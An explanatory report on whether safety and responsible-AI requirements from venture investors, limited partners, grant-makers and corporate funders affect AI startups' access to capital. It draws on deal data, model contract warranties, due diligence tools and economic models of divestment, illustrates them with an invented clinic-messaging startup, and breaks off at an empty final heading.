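# Do Safety Requirements From Investors and Funders Change Which AI Projects Get Money?

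## How AI projects are funded and where a safety check can enter

In safety screening, a funder checks an AI project against safety or responsibility criteria before or during funding. The funder may be a venture capital firm that buys shares in a startup, a foundation or public agency that gives research grants, or a technology company that supplies money, computing power or data. Typical safety criteria are testing for harmful behaviour, records of where training data came from, a named person accountable for the system, a plan for handling incidents, and safeguards against misuse. Many investors use the broader term "responsible AI", which also covers bias, privacy and transparency. Some treat it as part of ESG, the environmental, social and governance criteria that large investors apply across their portfolios.

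AI startups and research groups usually rely on outside money for years before they earn revenue. A funder who insists on a safety measure could therefore affect a project's access to capital, meaning whether it gets money, how much, how fast, at what price and on what terms. Whether funders have that effect depends in part on who holds the money and how late in a deal they can still refuse.

### The routes money takes

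Pension funds, university endowments and other institutions commit money to a venture capital fund as limited partners (LPs). The venture firm that runs the fund then chooses startups and buys minority stakes in them, hoping to sell at a profit some years later, when another company buys the startup or the startup lists on a stock exchange. In principle, an LP could require safety screening from every firm it backs. But PRI, a United Nations-supported network of institutional investors, interviewed venture managers and asset owners for a report on responsible investment in venture capital and found that LPs have little such leverage. Successful venture firms compete for founders rather than for LPs, an LP that asks environmental, social and governance (ESG) questions can get a reputation for being difficult, and founders hold the most influence.

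Most of the money US venture funds raised recently went to large funds, which depend least on any single LP. According to NVCA, the trade association of American venture firms, US venture funds raised $108.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Funds of $500 million or more raised 78.1% of it, though they were only 6% of the funds that closed. First-time funds, which would find it hardest to refuse an LP's conditions, raised about 4.5%.

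Large technology companies also fund AI projects, both by buying shares and in other ways. According to PitchBook and NVCA's *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), corporate investors took part in 21.1% of US venture deals with known investors in the first half of 2026. Those deals accounted for 82.6% of the money, including what other investors put into the same rounds. Some of the same companies give out cloud credits, which are prepaid computing time. Dominguez (2026) mentions Google Cloud credits of up to $350,000 in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, an investor newsletter. Others offer access to data or run accelerators, which are short programmes that give young companies a little money, training and introductions. For a company with no revenue, free computing may matter as much as cash, and the supplier can attach conditions through its terms of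 use.

Public research agencies and charitable foundations award grants by inviting proposals from researchers, having reviewers score them, and paying the winners, usually through their university and often in instalments. Unlike an investor, a grant-maker takes no ownership and expects no profit. It can refuse a proposal, ask for an ethics or safety review before it releases money, or hold back the next instalment. Most calls for proposals draw more good ones than the budget can cover, so a grant-maker has less reason than a venture firm to fear that a demanding condition will drive the best applicants elsewhere.

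### How much of the money goes to AI

AI startups now receive most of the world's venture capital. In the third quarter of 2026 they raised $102 billion of a global $159 billion, or 64%, according to Crunchbase data reported in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). The share is higher in the United States, where NVCA puts it at 82.7% of the $515.8 billion that venture investors spent from January to September. NVCA's yearbook (2026) put the US share at 65.4% for 2025 and 50.9% for 2024.

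These totals depend on who is counting and how they define an AI company. KPMG's figure for the same third quarter, in Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026), is about $12 billion higher than Crunchbase's. Estimates of AI's share of venture capital differ far more. For 2025, the share is 61 percent in OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) but "more than a quarter" in Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026). Different definitions probably explain most of that gap, since almost any software company can now describe itself as an AI company.

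Most of the money goes to very few companies. In 2025, half of all US deal value went into 0.05% of completed deals, according to year-end figures from PitchBook and NVCA. That is about eight of the 15,352 deals in the NVCA yearbook. In the first quarter of 2026, investors put $195.6 billion into five companies, according to PitchBook and NVCA. OpenAI's $122 billion raise alone was more than a third of the $332.9 billion worldwide total for that quarter in KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026). AI companies accounted for 43% of US deals in the first half of 2026 but 86% of the dollars.

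A study that adds up dollars therefore mostly measures funding for a few frontier developers. If safety screening stopped a thousand seed rounds of $4 million each, the loss would be $4 billion, which is less than 1% of what US startups raised in those six months and too small to notice in the total.

### One funding round, step by step

Tern, an invented startup with eleven employees, sells clinics an AI agent that answers patients' messages and books their appointments. It wants to raise $17 million in a Series A, usually the first large round after seed money. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?*, by Gompers, Gornall and Kaplan, gives the most detailed picture of the screening Tern faces, based on a survey of 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms in 2015 and 2016. For every deal it closed, the average firm considered 101 companies, met the managers of 28, discussed 10 among the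 partners, began due diligence on 4.8 and offered terms to 1.7. These numbers predate the AI boom, and the most sought-after AI rounds may now skip steps, but the order of the steps is the same.

A safety check can happen as soon as someone at the venture firm reads Tern's two-page summary. If the firm has a policy against AI in medical settings, it rejects Tern at that point. PRI lists tailored exclusion policies among the practices that already work in venture capital. An exclusion applies to all 101 companies and takes almost no work to apply. But because it sorts by category, it cannot separate a careful medical startup from a careless one. The firm can also reject a startup this way without anyone outside learning of it.

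If Tern reaches due diligence, the investigation an investor makes before committing money, the firm can ask how Tern tests the agent, whose messages it trained on and who responds when something goes wrong. For an average deal, which took 83 days to close, the surveyed firms spent 118 hours on due diligence and called ten references. Those hours must also cover questions about the market and the founders. By this stage about 96 of the 101 companies have already dropped out, so a safety questionnaire sent only now doesn't affect them. Gompers and colleagues also asked firms what drives selection, and their eight factors included the management team, which 95% of firms called important, and fit with the fund, but nothing about safety. Firms sometimes offer terms before formal due diligence to lock up a deal, and any safety questions then come after the offer.

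The offer is a term sheet, a summary of the conditions on which the firm will invest. Lawyers turn it into a contract, which can include a safety term such as a warranty. A warranty is a contractual statement that something is true, with liability if it is not. Tern might warrant, for example, that it had the right to use its training data. Gompers and colleagues note that problems with warranties can end a deal between the term sheet and the closing. But firms offer 1.7 term sheets for each deal they close, partly because rivals make competing offers, so a founder who dislikes a clause may be able to accept another firm's offer.

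The firm could also pay in parts, or tranches, with $10 million up front and $7 million after an outside tester has tried the agent on messages about emergencies. The test would be a funding condition, a requirement that Tern must meet to receive or keep the money. Many of the largest current rounds come in tranches or include earlier commitments, according to PitchBook and NVCA, although the milestones need not involve safety.

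Once the round closes, the investor owns perhaps 17% of Tern. Venture stakes generally run from 1% to 20%, often with a board seat, by PRI's estimate, whereas a buyout firm usually owns more than half. A director can ask for incident reports and object to a hasty launch, but the other directors can outvote them. The investor may have more influence through follow-on funding, the money Tern will want in later rounds. *Responsible Investing in Tech and Venture Capital* (Winterberg, Manley and colleagues, 2020) identifies two more points where a safety check can enter, one when the venture firm raises its own money from LPs and the other at the exit, when the investors sell.

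### Four questions that need separate answers

Arguments about screening tend to conflate four questions: whether funders ask about safety, whether the answer ever changes a funding decision, whether money moves as a result, and whether the project's conduct or the direction of its research changes.

In Tern's round, a safety check could take place without changing the venture firm's decision, Tern's access to capital or the product. Suppose the firm sends a safety questionnaire and an assistant files the reply unread. The firm has asked about safety, but the reply has no effect on its decision. PRI found something similar in venture ESG work, where responsibility too often lay with investor-relations staff who had no role in investment decisions. If the partners instead read the reply, dislike it and decline to invest, the reply has affected that firm's decision. But if a rival invests the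 same $17 million a week later at the same valuation, Tern's access to capital is unchanged. If Tern needs four more months and has to accept a lower valuation, its access to capital has changed, but the agent may go on answering patients exactly as before.

Safety requirements can also change what a company does without changing how much money it raises. Tern's founders might hear that investors now ask about testing, run some tests, and discover that the agent mishandles messages about chest pain. They might then fix the problem and raise the same sum they would have raised anyway. A researcher who looked only at funding totals would miss this effect.

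Each answer therefore usually needs its own evidence. A published questionnaire is good evidence that a funder asks about safety. To find out whether the replies affect decisions, researchers have to observe those decisions or at least get honest accounts from investors. Showing that a check changes which projects get money requires data on funding outcomes and a credible estimate of what would have happened without the check. Claims that it changes what funded teams do require an examination of the product or research after the money is paid.

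### Measures of access to capital

Researchers can measure access to capital in several ways, and a safety check might affect one measure and leave the rest alone.

| Measure | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Share of applicants who receive an offer, a closed round or a grant | Deal databases rarely include refused applicants |
| Amount | Dollars in the round or award | Headlines may include money that investors promised earlier |
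| Speed | Days from first contact to payment; months between rounds | The date of first contact is usually private |
| Price | Valuation before the round, and the share of the company that investors get for their money | The published valuation may be the highest price in the round |
| Terms | Control rights, priority in a sale, tranches, warranties, board seats | The parties often keep them secret |
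| Follow-on funding | Whether and when the project raises money again | Young companies have had less time to do so |

Doubts about safety can lower the price investors pay for a stake in a company. If investors value Tern at $83 million before the round and put in $17 million, the company is worth $100 million afterwards and they own 17% of it. If safety doubts reduce the starting valuation to $51 million, the same $17 million buys 25%. Tern raises the same amount either way, so a study that looked only at approvals or amounts would miss the lower valuation.

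In data from PitchBook and NVCA, the median valuation in Series A rounds in the first half of 2026 was $83 million for AI companies and $44 million for other companies. From Series D onward, the medians were $4.25 billion and $644 million. Startups with a responsible-AI policy will therefore show higher valuations if they are compared with startups in general, but most of the difference may come simply from being AI companies.

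Headline figures for the largest rounds can also overstate the new money. PitchBook and NVCA point out that investors had already committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round, so the new money was $50 billion. At the weaker end of the market, deals with undisclosed terms often have flat or falling valuations, or special protection for the investor. A penalty for poor safety practice would likely show up in these deals.

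### Why comparing funded with unfunded projects misleads

When startups with safety policies are compared with startups without them, a funding gap that existed before any screening can easily be mistaken for an effect of screening. This is a selection effect. Suppose that 100 of 200 startups have experienced founders, and that investors fund 50% of those startups and 10% of the others without considering safety policies. Suppose also that 60 of the startups with experienced founders have a policy, compared with 20 of the others. Investors would then fund 32 of the 80 startups with a policy (40%) and 28 of the 120 without one (23%), even though the policies had no effect on their decisions.

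The same problem affects claims about what investors do for companies after they invest. Sørensen's 2007 study, which Gompers and colleagues cite, modeled how investors and companies match, and attributed roughly 60% of venture returns to finding and choosing companies and 40% to what investors add later. Sørensen studied financial returns, so the split does not carry over to safety. It does give reason for suspicion when a venture firm credits its own requirements for its portfolio companies' good conduct, because the firm may have picked companies that already behaved well.

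Funding can also lead companies to adopt safety policies. Winterberg and colleagues observe that young companies typically lack working risk-management and legal departments. A founder with six months of cash left is unlikely to hire a head of safety, but after a $17 million round, Tern can afford one. A researcher who compares company policies in December with funding totals for the same year will see that the funded companies have policies, but not that the funding paid for them. Checking whether each policy came before or after each round helps, though a founder who expects to close a round may well start hiring before the money arrives.

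Commercial databases record only completed deals, so they miss startups that an investor turned away over their safety answers, or whose founders saw the questionnaire and never applied, unless someone else funds them. PitchBook and NVCA also leave out money that startups receive as part of an accelerator programme, which is where some of the smallest projects would meet their first safety check. The startups that do get funded are an unusual sample. In an analysis by Nnamdi Iregbulem that Dominguez summarises, investors priced new seed rounds at ten times the value of the median existing seed-stage startup. Figures for past quarters can also change. Reuters' *Anthropic Hogged Q3 AI Venture Funding* (2025) used Crunchbase data to put AI's share of global venture funding at 46% for the third quarter of 2025, but a year later the Crunchbase comparison in International Business Times implied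 50%.

Better study designs avoid parts of this problem. Researchers can show investors invented companies that differ only in their safety practices, or track funding before and after a rule changes for some companies but not others. Unlike venture databases, grant-makers usually have files on the applicants they rejected, often with the reviewers' scores. Researchers with access to those files can compare projects that narrowly won funding with projects that narrowly lost.

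## What venture investors and corporate funders ask of AI companies

Venture investors raise safety with AI companies in public pledges, in questions before a deal, and in the contract. An investor that breaks its own pledge risks embarrassment at most. A company's bad answers can end a deal, but only if the investor's partners care about them. A contract clause can give the investor a legal claim, but the AI clauses in the standard American contract mostly protect the startup's secrets and its ownership of its software. They do little for people the product might harm.

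### The Responsible Innovation Labs pledge

In November 2023 the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) published voluntary commitments on responsible AI for startups and their investors. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo joined the launch, and 35 investors had signed by then, according to Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023). Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture firm General Catalyst, and two former executives of the payments company Stripe founded RIL, according to Fortune's *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage responsible AI use* (2023).

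Signatories commit to win support for responsible AI inside their organisations, be open about how they build AI systems, forecast risks and benefits, audit and test products for safety, and keep improving. Forecasting and testing come closest to safety criteria, while the rest concern management and openness. A separate protocol explains step by step how to carry out each commitment, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

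The commitments are weaker for investors than for startups. While RIL was still drafting them, Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023) described a framework under which venture firms would "consider certain commitments" during due diligence and encourage their portfolio companies to do the same. Since the commitments are voluntary, a firm can consider a startup's lack of testing and still invest without breaking a contract.

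By February 2024, Lowenstein Sandler counted over 100 signatories. That figure combines venture funds with "others in the technology industry", so fewer than 100 funds may have promised to screen their deals. Lowenstein Sandler also predicted that signatories would look for detailed testing protocols, evidence of governance, and red-teaming (attacking a product to find its flaws). That prediction came only three months after the launch and is weak evidence that any signatory later turned a startup down.

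Other investors have published their own principles. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* asks investors to consider how an investment affects free and open societies, and to keep adversaries and criminals from exploiting the technology. The second request is closer to a misuse safeguard than most of the RIL list, but it is also voluntary.

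### Questions before the deal

Investors' due diligence on AI often means finding out whether the product works. UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026), from the University of Tennessee, gives investors three questions for a 15-minute first call. Can the company give a live, unscripted demonstration on inputs the investor supplies? What is its gross margin on AI revenue? Who are its three biggest business customers, and what do they use the product for every day? The framework then addresses whether the AI is real, because some companies have claimed automation while secretly relying on human workers.

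None of the three questions is about safety, but the demonstration could easily become a small safety test. Tern, the invented startup whose AI agent answers patients' messages for clinics, would have to let the investor type anything. The investor could then write as a patient with chest pain and see how the agent responds, whereas most other checks investors make before a deal rely on what the company tells them.

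The Canadian venture firm Radical Ventures published a framework for examining AI companies' responsibility practices, developed with the Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre. Radical has declined to invest in certain startups over AI safety risks, according to The Logic's *As AI funding booms, Radical Ventures launches new tool to help investors*. Safety screening therefore changed some funding decisions by the firm's own account, though the startups may have found money elsewhere. Radical does not ask other funds to avoid the same products. It also sets no common threshold for acceptable risk, so two firms could use the framework on the same startup and reach opposite decisions.

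Public bodies and universities offer similar help. The Inter-American Development Bank's *fAIr Venture* provides open-source software for analysing ethical risks in AI investments. Santa Clara University's *Responsible AI Assessment & Benchmark for Venture Capital and AI Companies* compares companies with their peers, and the university promotes it partly as preparation for selling to large businesses and governments.

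### One company and the 2025 due diligence tool

Late in 2025, Reframe Venture, ImpactVC and Project Liberty Institute released a Responsible AI Due Diligence Tool for venture firms. Reframe Venture is a network of venture firms and limited partners (LPs), ImpactVC is a network of venture firms that seek social benefits, and Project Liberty Institute works on data and AI policy. They developed the tool through a working group, interviews and meetings with investors, LPs, startup operators and academics. Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025) describes the tool as a guide to what is worth asking, "not a form to send directly to founders". Fewer than half of the 56 investors in a later Reframe survey covered responsible AI in due diligence at all, according to UK Private Capital (2026).

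Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) describes a tool that helps investors find a company's strengths, its possible blind spots, hidden "debt", and the effects of its choices of data, suppliers and design. The tool's questions vary with the company's sector and stage. A partner at a venture firm could discuss these topics with Tern in their own words.

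The questions investors and funders ask should depend first on a company's sector and stage. A company that answers patients should face harder questions about emergencies and health data than one that writes advertising copy. Tern, with eleven employees, would not be expected to have a safety department, but someone there should be able to explain what happens when the agent gets a message wrong.

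Asked about strengths, the founders might say that a nurse reads 200 of the agent's conversations every week and logs the errors. The partner can ask for the log. If Tern keeps the log for its own use, it is probably more reliable than anything the founders wrote for investors.

A partner who asks about blind spots may learn that Tern has tested whether the agent books the right appointment, but only with messages in clear English. Until then, the founders may not have thought to test a message in which a patient asks to move Thursday's appointment and mentions in passing that their chest has felt tight since yesterday.

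"Debt" here means shortcuts that save money now and cost more later. Tern's agent runs on another company's model. When the supplier retires that model, Tern will have to repeat its tests on the replacement, and it hasn't set aside time or money for that. Tern has also taken a shortcut in governance by relying on its chief technology officer as the only person who knows how to switch the agent off. If the agent starts giving bad advice overnight, staff will have to reach her before they can stop it.

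The partner can then trace how Tern's choices of data, suppliers and design affect reliability, users' trust, legal compliance and the company's control over its product. Tern trained the agent on 240,000 old messages from three clinics, and one clinic's contract does not mention training. In ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI*, Paul Fehlinger of Project Liberty Institute asks whether an investor can back a digital health company at Series A if the source of its training data is unclear. The article also names autonomy and oversight as due diligence topics. The partner might ask Tern whether the agent can cancel an appointment without a person's approval.

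After reading the answers, the partner could decline to invest, offer a lower price, require changes before closing or invest on the original terms. The partner could also have the commercial problems fixed and leave the medical one. The tool helps investors look for what is "material", which in investing usually means what could affect a company's value. Missing permission to use training data is clearly material, because a clinic could sue. A mishandled emergency is material if it leads to a lawsuit or loses Tern a customer. If the patient never learns that the agent was at fault, the harm may be just as serious but have no effect on Tern's value.

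The tool also seems designed for products like Tern's rather than for the most serious risks of frontier AI. Reframe Venture released it with an introduction to how AI works, described as having "no superintelligence talk". Its version of responsible AI covers privacy, users' control and dependence on suppliers as well as safety.

### AI promises in model contracts

If the firm goes ahead, its lawyers will probably start from a model contract. In the United States, this is often NVCA's model stock purchase agreement. BVCA, the UK trade association for private equity and venture capital, publishes the British equivalent, and its *Model Documents For Early Stage Investments* encourages investors and founders to start from its documents. Both associations have added warranties about AI, but the parties can change or delete them.

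Day Pitney's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Representations and Warranties Emerge in Venture Financing Transactions* (2024) sets out the promises about generative AI in the April 2024 version of the NVCA agreement. The company promises that:

1. it uses generative AI tools in compliance with licences, consents, agreements and laws;
2. it does not enter sensitive personal information, trade secrets or confidential information into these tools, unless the tool does not use such inputs for training or to improve the provider's services;
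3. it has not used the tools to develop intellectual property that it wants to keep as its own in a way that it believes would materially affect its ownership or rights.

At Tern, the first promise would cover an engineer's use of a coding assistant. An employee who pasted patients' messages into a free chatbot might make the second one false. The third would matter if AI had written much of Tern's code, since content without a human author may not qualify for copyright. All three promises are about how Tern's staff use other companies' tools, so Tern could truthfully make them even if its own agent told patients with chest pain to book an appointment for next week. More general promises elsewhere in the contract, such as one to comply with the law, might still cover the agent's advice.

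The British warranties come much closer to safety criteria. BVCA added them to its model documents for Series A rounds in 2025, according to Davis Polk's *BVCA updates its model documents*. Orrick, a law firm that took part in the BVCA working group, compares them with the American ones in *Part 1* (2026), a guide for German startups. The British warranties cover all AI and machine learning. They address whether the company collected its data lawfully, including by scraping websites, and whether it can document where the data came from. The company also promises that its AI systems do not produce inaccurate or biased results, pose a risk or cause harm. It must have governance policies and be able to explain the AI's decisions in terms a person can understand.

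Almost no medical AI company could make the promise about harm if it is taken literally, because any agent that answers enough patients will eventually give one of them a wrong answer. Founders can negotiate softer wording. The British model offers an optional phrase that limits the promise to comply with AI legislation to matters the company is aware of, and founders could ask for a similar limit elsewhere.

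A limit of that kind can discourage testing. If Tern has tested its agent and knows about the chest-pain problem, it must tell the investor or break its promise, but if it has never tested the agent, it may be able to say honestly that it knows of no problem. Lawyers differ on how far ignorance protects a company. Orrick reads the British qualifier as covering what the company knows or should know. But Norton Rose Fulbright's *Updates to the model documents* (2025) notes that BVCA replaced wording about what named people should reasonably have known with a requirement to make reasonable enquiries of certain individuals. Such enquiries would reveal a problem Tern's engineers had already found, but would not make them run a new test.

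In October 2025, NVCA also added promises about US national security rules. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) explains that one set concerns American investment in semiconductors, AI and quantum computing linked to China and other "countries of concern". Another concerns foreign access to government-related data and to bulk personal data, including health information. Both investors and companies must make promises about their foreign ties. A false statement can therefore lead to government action as well as a claim from the other party. These rules limit who can own or use sensitive technology and data, but a company can follow them without testing how its AI behaves.

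Contracts between startups and investors are usually private, so it is hard to tell how often the AI clauses survive negotiation. One signed *Series A Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement*, made public through a Canadian stock exchange, has a detailed section on intellectual property but no generative-AI promise in it. The agreement dates from April 2025, a year after NVCA published the clause, but a single contract cannot show what is typical.

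### Who pays if a promise is false

In the American and British model documents, the company makes the promises and its founders are not personally liable for them. An earlier NVCA revision removed founders from the purchase agreement. According to a summary on JD Supra, it was generally accepted in the market that founders should not be personally liable after the seed stage, unless they receive money from the deal or due diligence raises heightened concerns. In 2023, the BVCA made the company the only party giving warranties, but Norton Rose Fulbright reports that many investors still want founders to back those warranties. Orrick notes that founders in Germany typically give warranties as well.

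That difference could affect how carefully a founder tests the agent before signing. Suppose Tern's investor owns 17% of the company and wins a claim for $2 million. If Tern pays, the company is worth about $2 million less, and the investor bears roughly $340,000 of that loss through its own shares. Employees and other shareholders bear most of the rest. A founder who had to pay personally would have a much stronger reason to test the agent first.

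A company can also avoid liability by telling the investor about a problem. Northridge Law's *Early-stage investments* explains that British deals use a disclosure letter for this, and that an investor cannot base a claim on anything the letter discloses. The signed agreement from April 2025 similarly has a schedule of exceptions to the company's promises. Orrick's *Part 2* (2026) suggests that founders may do better to spend their time on disclosures than on negotiating the wording, because investors will see that the founders have thought about the risks.

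Disclosure may be the most useful effect of these clauses. Tern might write that its agent mishandled 9 of 400 test messages about emergencies. The investor would lose the right to sue over that problem but would learn about it before investing. Whether patients benefit depends on what the investor does next.

Investors seem to rarely bring warranty claims after closing. When BVCA revised its model documents in 2023, it removed the minimum size for claims because "investor warranty claims remain uncommon", according to Legal 500's *BVCA model documents for early stage investments updated* (2023). The law firm Harper James notes that the same revision gave investors 18 months to bring a claim. That limit would rule out a claim over a flaw in an AI product that took two years to appear.

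### Why a warranty is not a safety test

A safety test produces evidence about how a product behaves. An outside tester might send Tern's agent 400 messages about emergencies and count how many it passes to a nurse. A warranty only determines who pays if a statement turns out to be false. The founder may test the product before signing, and the investor may ask to see the results, but a company can sign without either step.

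Warranties also cover only particular dates. In the April 2025 agreement, the company warrants that its statements are true at the first closing and, where applicable, when it sells additional shares. If Tern changes the model behind its agent the following month, the earlier warranty does not cover the new version, but a tester could run the same 400 messages on it.

The two also protect different people. If the agent gives dangerous advice, the investor can claim the money it lost because Tern was worth less than the investor believed. The patient is not a party to the contract and gets nothing from that claim. A test before launch could prevent the patient's injury.

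### Payments that depend on a result

An investor can make a safety test binding by paying in tranches, as Tern's investor might, and withholding a payment until the company passes. NVCA once removed such milestone payments from its standard agreement because mainly biotechnology investors used them, but it restored them as an option in October 2025. Foley & Lardner mentions milestones such as $10 million in annual recurring revenue or approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

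Drug investors already tie funding to regulatory approval, which depends partly on safety. Most AI products need no comparable approval, so Tern and its investor would have to design their own test. They might agree that Tern will receive its remaining $7 million once the agent forwards 495 of 500 emergency messages to a nurse within one minute. They would also have to choose the messages, appoint a tester and decide whether Tern could retake the test.

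Foley & Lardner says milestone payments are spreading to younger technology companies and warns that disputes over them are increasing. The parties may disagree about whether the company met its target, and a startup can run out of cash while they argue. If Tern fails its test by three messages, the investor must either withhold $7 million from a company it partly owns or waive the condition. Even so, a payment that depends on a test gives Tern a much more direct reason to fix its agent than a promise that the agent is harmless does.

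### What limited partners ask of venture firms

Limited partners (LPs) usually ask a venture firm about its methods rather than examining startups themselves. They ask when they first invest and again when the firm raises its next fund. PRI's *Responsible Investment DDQ for Venture Capital Limited Partners*, a standard questionnaire for this purpose, helps an LP assess a firm's responsible investment practices and the ESG risks in its investments. A firm could answer general ESG questions well and still have no method for checking AI products.

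Questions about AI are less standardised. Reframe Venture advises LPs to begin with simple ones, such as how a firm thinks about responsible AI. It also says some large LPs already require reporting on AI. LPs in the United States increasingly ask about AI risk directly and avoid the politically charged language of ESG, according to *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, an ImpactAlpha article by Reframe's research lead.

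Many LPs cannot judge the replies they get from venture firms. Researchers at VentureESG, which later became Reframe Venture, spoke to 26 of the largest institutions that invest in venture funds. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs* reports that only 19% of respondents thought they had enough expertise to develop their own approach to responsible investing in data and AI, against 75% for ESG in general. They tended to rely on the venture firms' knowledge but admitted they could not evaluate it well. Such an LP could reward the firm that writes the best answer.

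An LP that dislikes a venture firm's answer can refuse to invest in the fund or in the firm's next one. Pandian and Dunbar of PRI heard anecdotally that some LPs were reluctant even to ask because they feared venture firms would shut them out of funds. Reframe Venture argues that LPs have more power than they think, particularly when venture firms struggle to raise money.

LPs can also get binding terms through the fund's documents or a side letter, a separate agreement between the fund and one investor. Foley & Lardner mentions fund documents and side letters that restrict investments involving certain countries or types of data. An LP could also use a side letter to require safety testing. That would bind the venture firm, which would then have to put a matching term in its contract with each startup.

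### What corporate funders can require

A technology company that buys shares in a startup usually signs the same agreement as the other investors in the round. In the April 2025 contract, for example, the startup makes its promises to every purchaser. A corporate investor may know far more about AI than a venture firm, and so be better able to check whether those promises are true.

A corporate investor may also have less access to information after the deal. The 2025 BVCA documents include optional wording that lets a startup's board withhold information from corporate investors in some circumstances, such as a conflict of interest. Startups have good reason to want this, because a corporate investor may sell a competing product. But Tern might not want to share its test results with the company whose engineers could best understand them. Norton Rose Fulbright expects investors to resist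 the wording.

Cloud credits give a startup free computing, but they work differently from investment because they make the startup a customer that has to follow the supplier's terms of use. The supplier can typically suspend an account that breaks those terms without going to court, so its threat is quicker to carry out and more credible than an investor's warranty claim. But the terms mainly forbid certain activities, so Tern could obey a ban on harmful uses without ever testing how its agent handles an emergency. A ban that applies to every customer is also not a special condition of funding. An accelerator that supplies both credits and investment can combine these terms with an investor's contract.

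Technology companies have also influenced the voluntary standards. Responsible Innovation Labs' *Overview*, an outline from the drafting stage, lists employees of Meta, Salesforce and Anthropic in the core working group, and says OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the effort and were contributing to the protocol. Zendesk, a maker of customer-service software, supported the 2025 due diligence tool. These companies brought practical knowledge to the drafting, but they also had a commercial interest in standards that they and their business partners could meet.

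### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Stage | Binding? | Who verifies | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIL commitments | Before and after investment | No | Mainly the signatory itself | Possible loss of reputation |
| Due diligence questions, including the 2025 tool | Before the investor commits | No, but the investor can refuse to fund | The investor, often from the company's own answers | Rejection, a lower price or a demand for changes |
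| NVCA generative-AI warranties | Signing and closing | Yes, if the parties keep them | The company; the investor may check | A claim against the company, unless it disclosed the problem |
| BVCA AI warranties | Signing and closing | Yes, if the parties keep them | The company; the investor may check | A claim against the company, and sometimes its founders, unless they disclosed the problem |
| NVCA national security promises | Signing and closing | Yes, if the parties keep them | The company and each investor | A contract claim; possible government action |
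| Milestone payment tied to a safety test | After the first payment | Yes | Whoever the contract names | The investor can withhold the next payment |
| LP questionnaire | When an LP considers a fund | Usually not | The LP, often relying on the venture firm | The LP may not invest or return |
| LP side letter | When an LP joins a fund | Yes, on the venture firm | The LP and the venture firm | A contract claim against the fund |
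| Cloud-credit terms | While the startup uses the service | Yes | The supplier | Suspension or loss of credits |

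## What economic theory predicts when only some funders screen

A safety condition applies only to money from funders who insist on it. If one venture firm turns Tern down because nobody has tested its agent on emergencies, the founders can pitch to a firm that doesn't ask about such tests. Economists have modelled this situation since at least 2001, mostly for stock markets, where some investors refuse to own polluting companies and others buy the shares. Their models predict that refusal alone achieves little unless a large share of investors joins in, though money with a condition attached can do more. Refusal may also have more effect in venture capital than in stock markets, because a startup has fewer other funders to approach.

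### Substitution of capital

If some investors object to a profitable company and refuse to fund it, other investors can take their place. They will ask for a slightly better price because they are putting more of their money into one kind of company. The company still gets its funding, so the refusal affects it only through the change in price, and the effect depends on how large that change is.

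Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, attribute the price change to risk. Investors spread their money over many companies so that no single failure hurts them much. When green investors avoid polluters, the remaining investors have to hold more of the polluters' shares and carry more of their risk, which they will do only if the share price is lower. The lower price raises a polluter's cost of capital, the return it must offer to attract money. A polluter cleans up once that extra cost exceeds the cost of cleaning up. With realistic numbers in the model, no polluter does so until green investors control more than 20% of funds, and at the time they controlled at most 10%.

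Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, are more pessimistic. They approximate the effect of refusal with a short formula, which Berk and van Binsbergen set out in a 2023 presentation of the same work:

ΔR − ΔR* ≈ MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

- **ΔR** is the gap in expected return between the shunned companies and the rest when some investors refuse to hold the shunned ones. **ΔR*** is the same gap when nobody refuses. The difference is what refusal adds to the shunned companies' relative cost of capital.
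- **MRP**, the market risk premium, is the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over a safe asset. The estimate uses 6%.
- **V** is the shunned companies' share of the stock market's value, 27%.
- **γ** is the share of investors' wealth that refuses to hold them, 2%.
- **ρ** is the correlation between the returns of the two groups, which would be 1 if they always moved together. It was 0.93.

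With these numbers, refusal adds 0.44 basis points to the cost of capital. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a company with $100 million of capital would pay about $4,400 more a year. The effect is small largely because the two groups of shares are correlated, so an investor can replace one with the other at almost no added risk. The last term of the formula accounts for this correlation and shrinks the effect by 86%. Van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that some investors will hold more of the shunned stocks "for almost no inducement".

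The estimate stays small under other assumptions. If investors holding 33% of wealth refuse, the highest figure that industry groups give, the effect is 10.6 basis points. Investors who refuse would have to hold more than 80% of the market for the effect to be significant. Berk and van Binsbergen also studied companies that joined or left a stock index for socially responsible companies. Share prices rose by about 0.24% when companies joined, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

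These figures do not apply directly to Tern, because selling shares in an oil company only changes who owns them, while a venture investor provides new money. Berk and van Binsbergen make the same distinction. They expect direct funding to matter when a project would not otherwise get money, but think refusing to fund a profitable project will rarely stop it.

Venture firms also don't set prices as these models assume. Of the firms that Gompers and colleagues surveyed, 36% made no adjustment for risk, and those that set a target return wanted 31% a year on average. A difference of a few basis points would be negligible next to that. If refusal affects startups, it probably does so by making investors harder to find.

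### Conditions and votes

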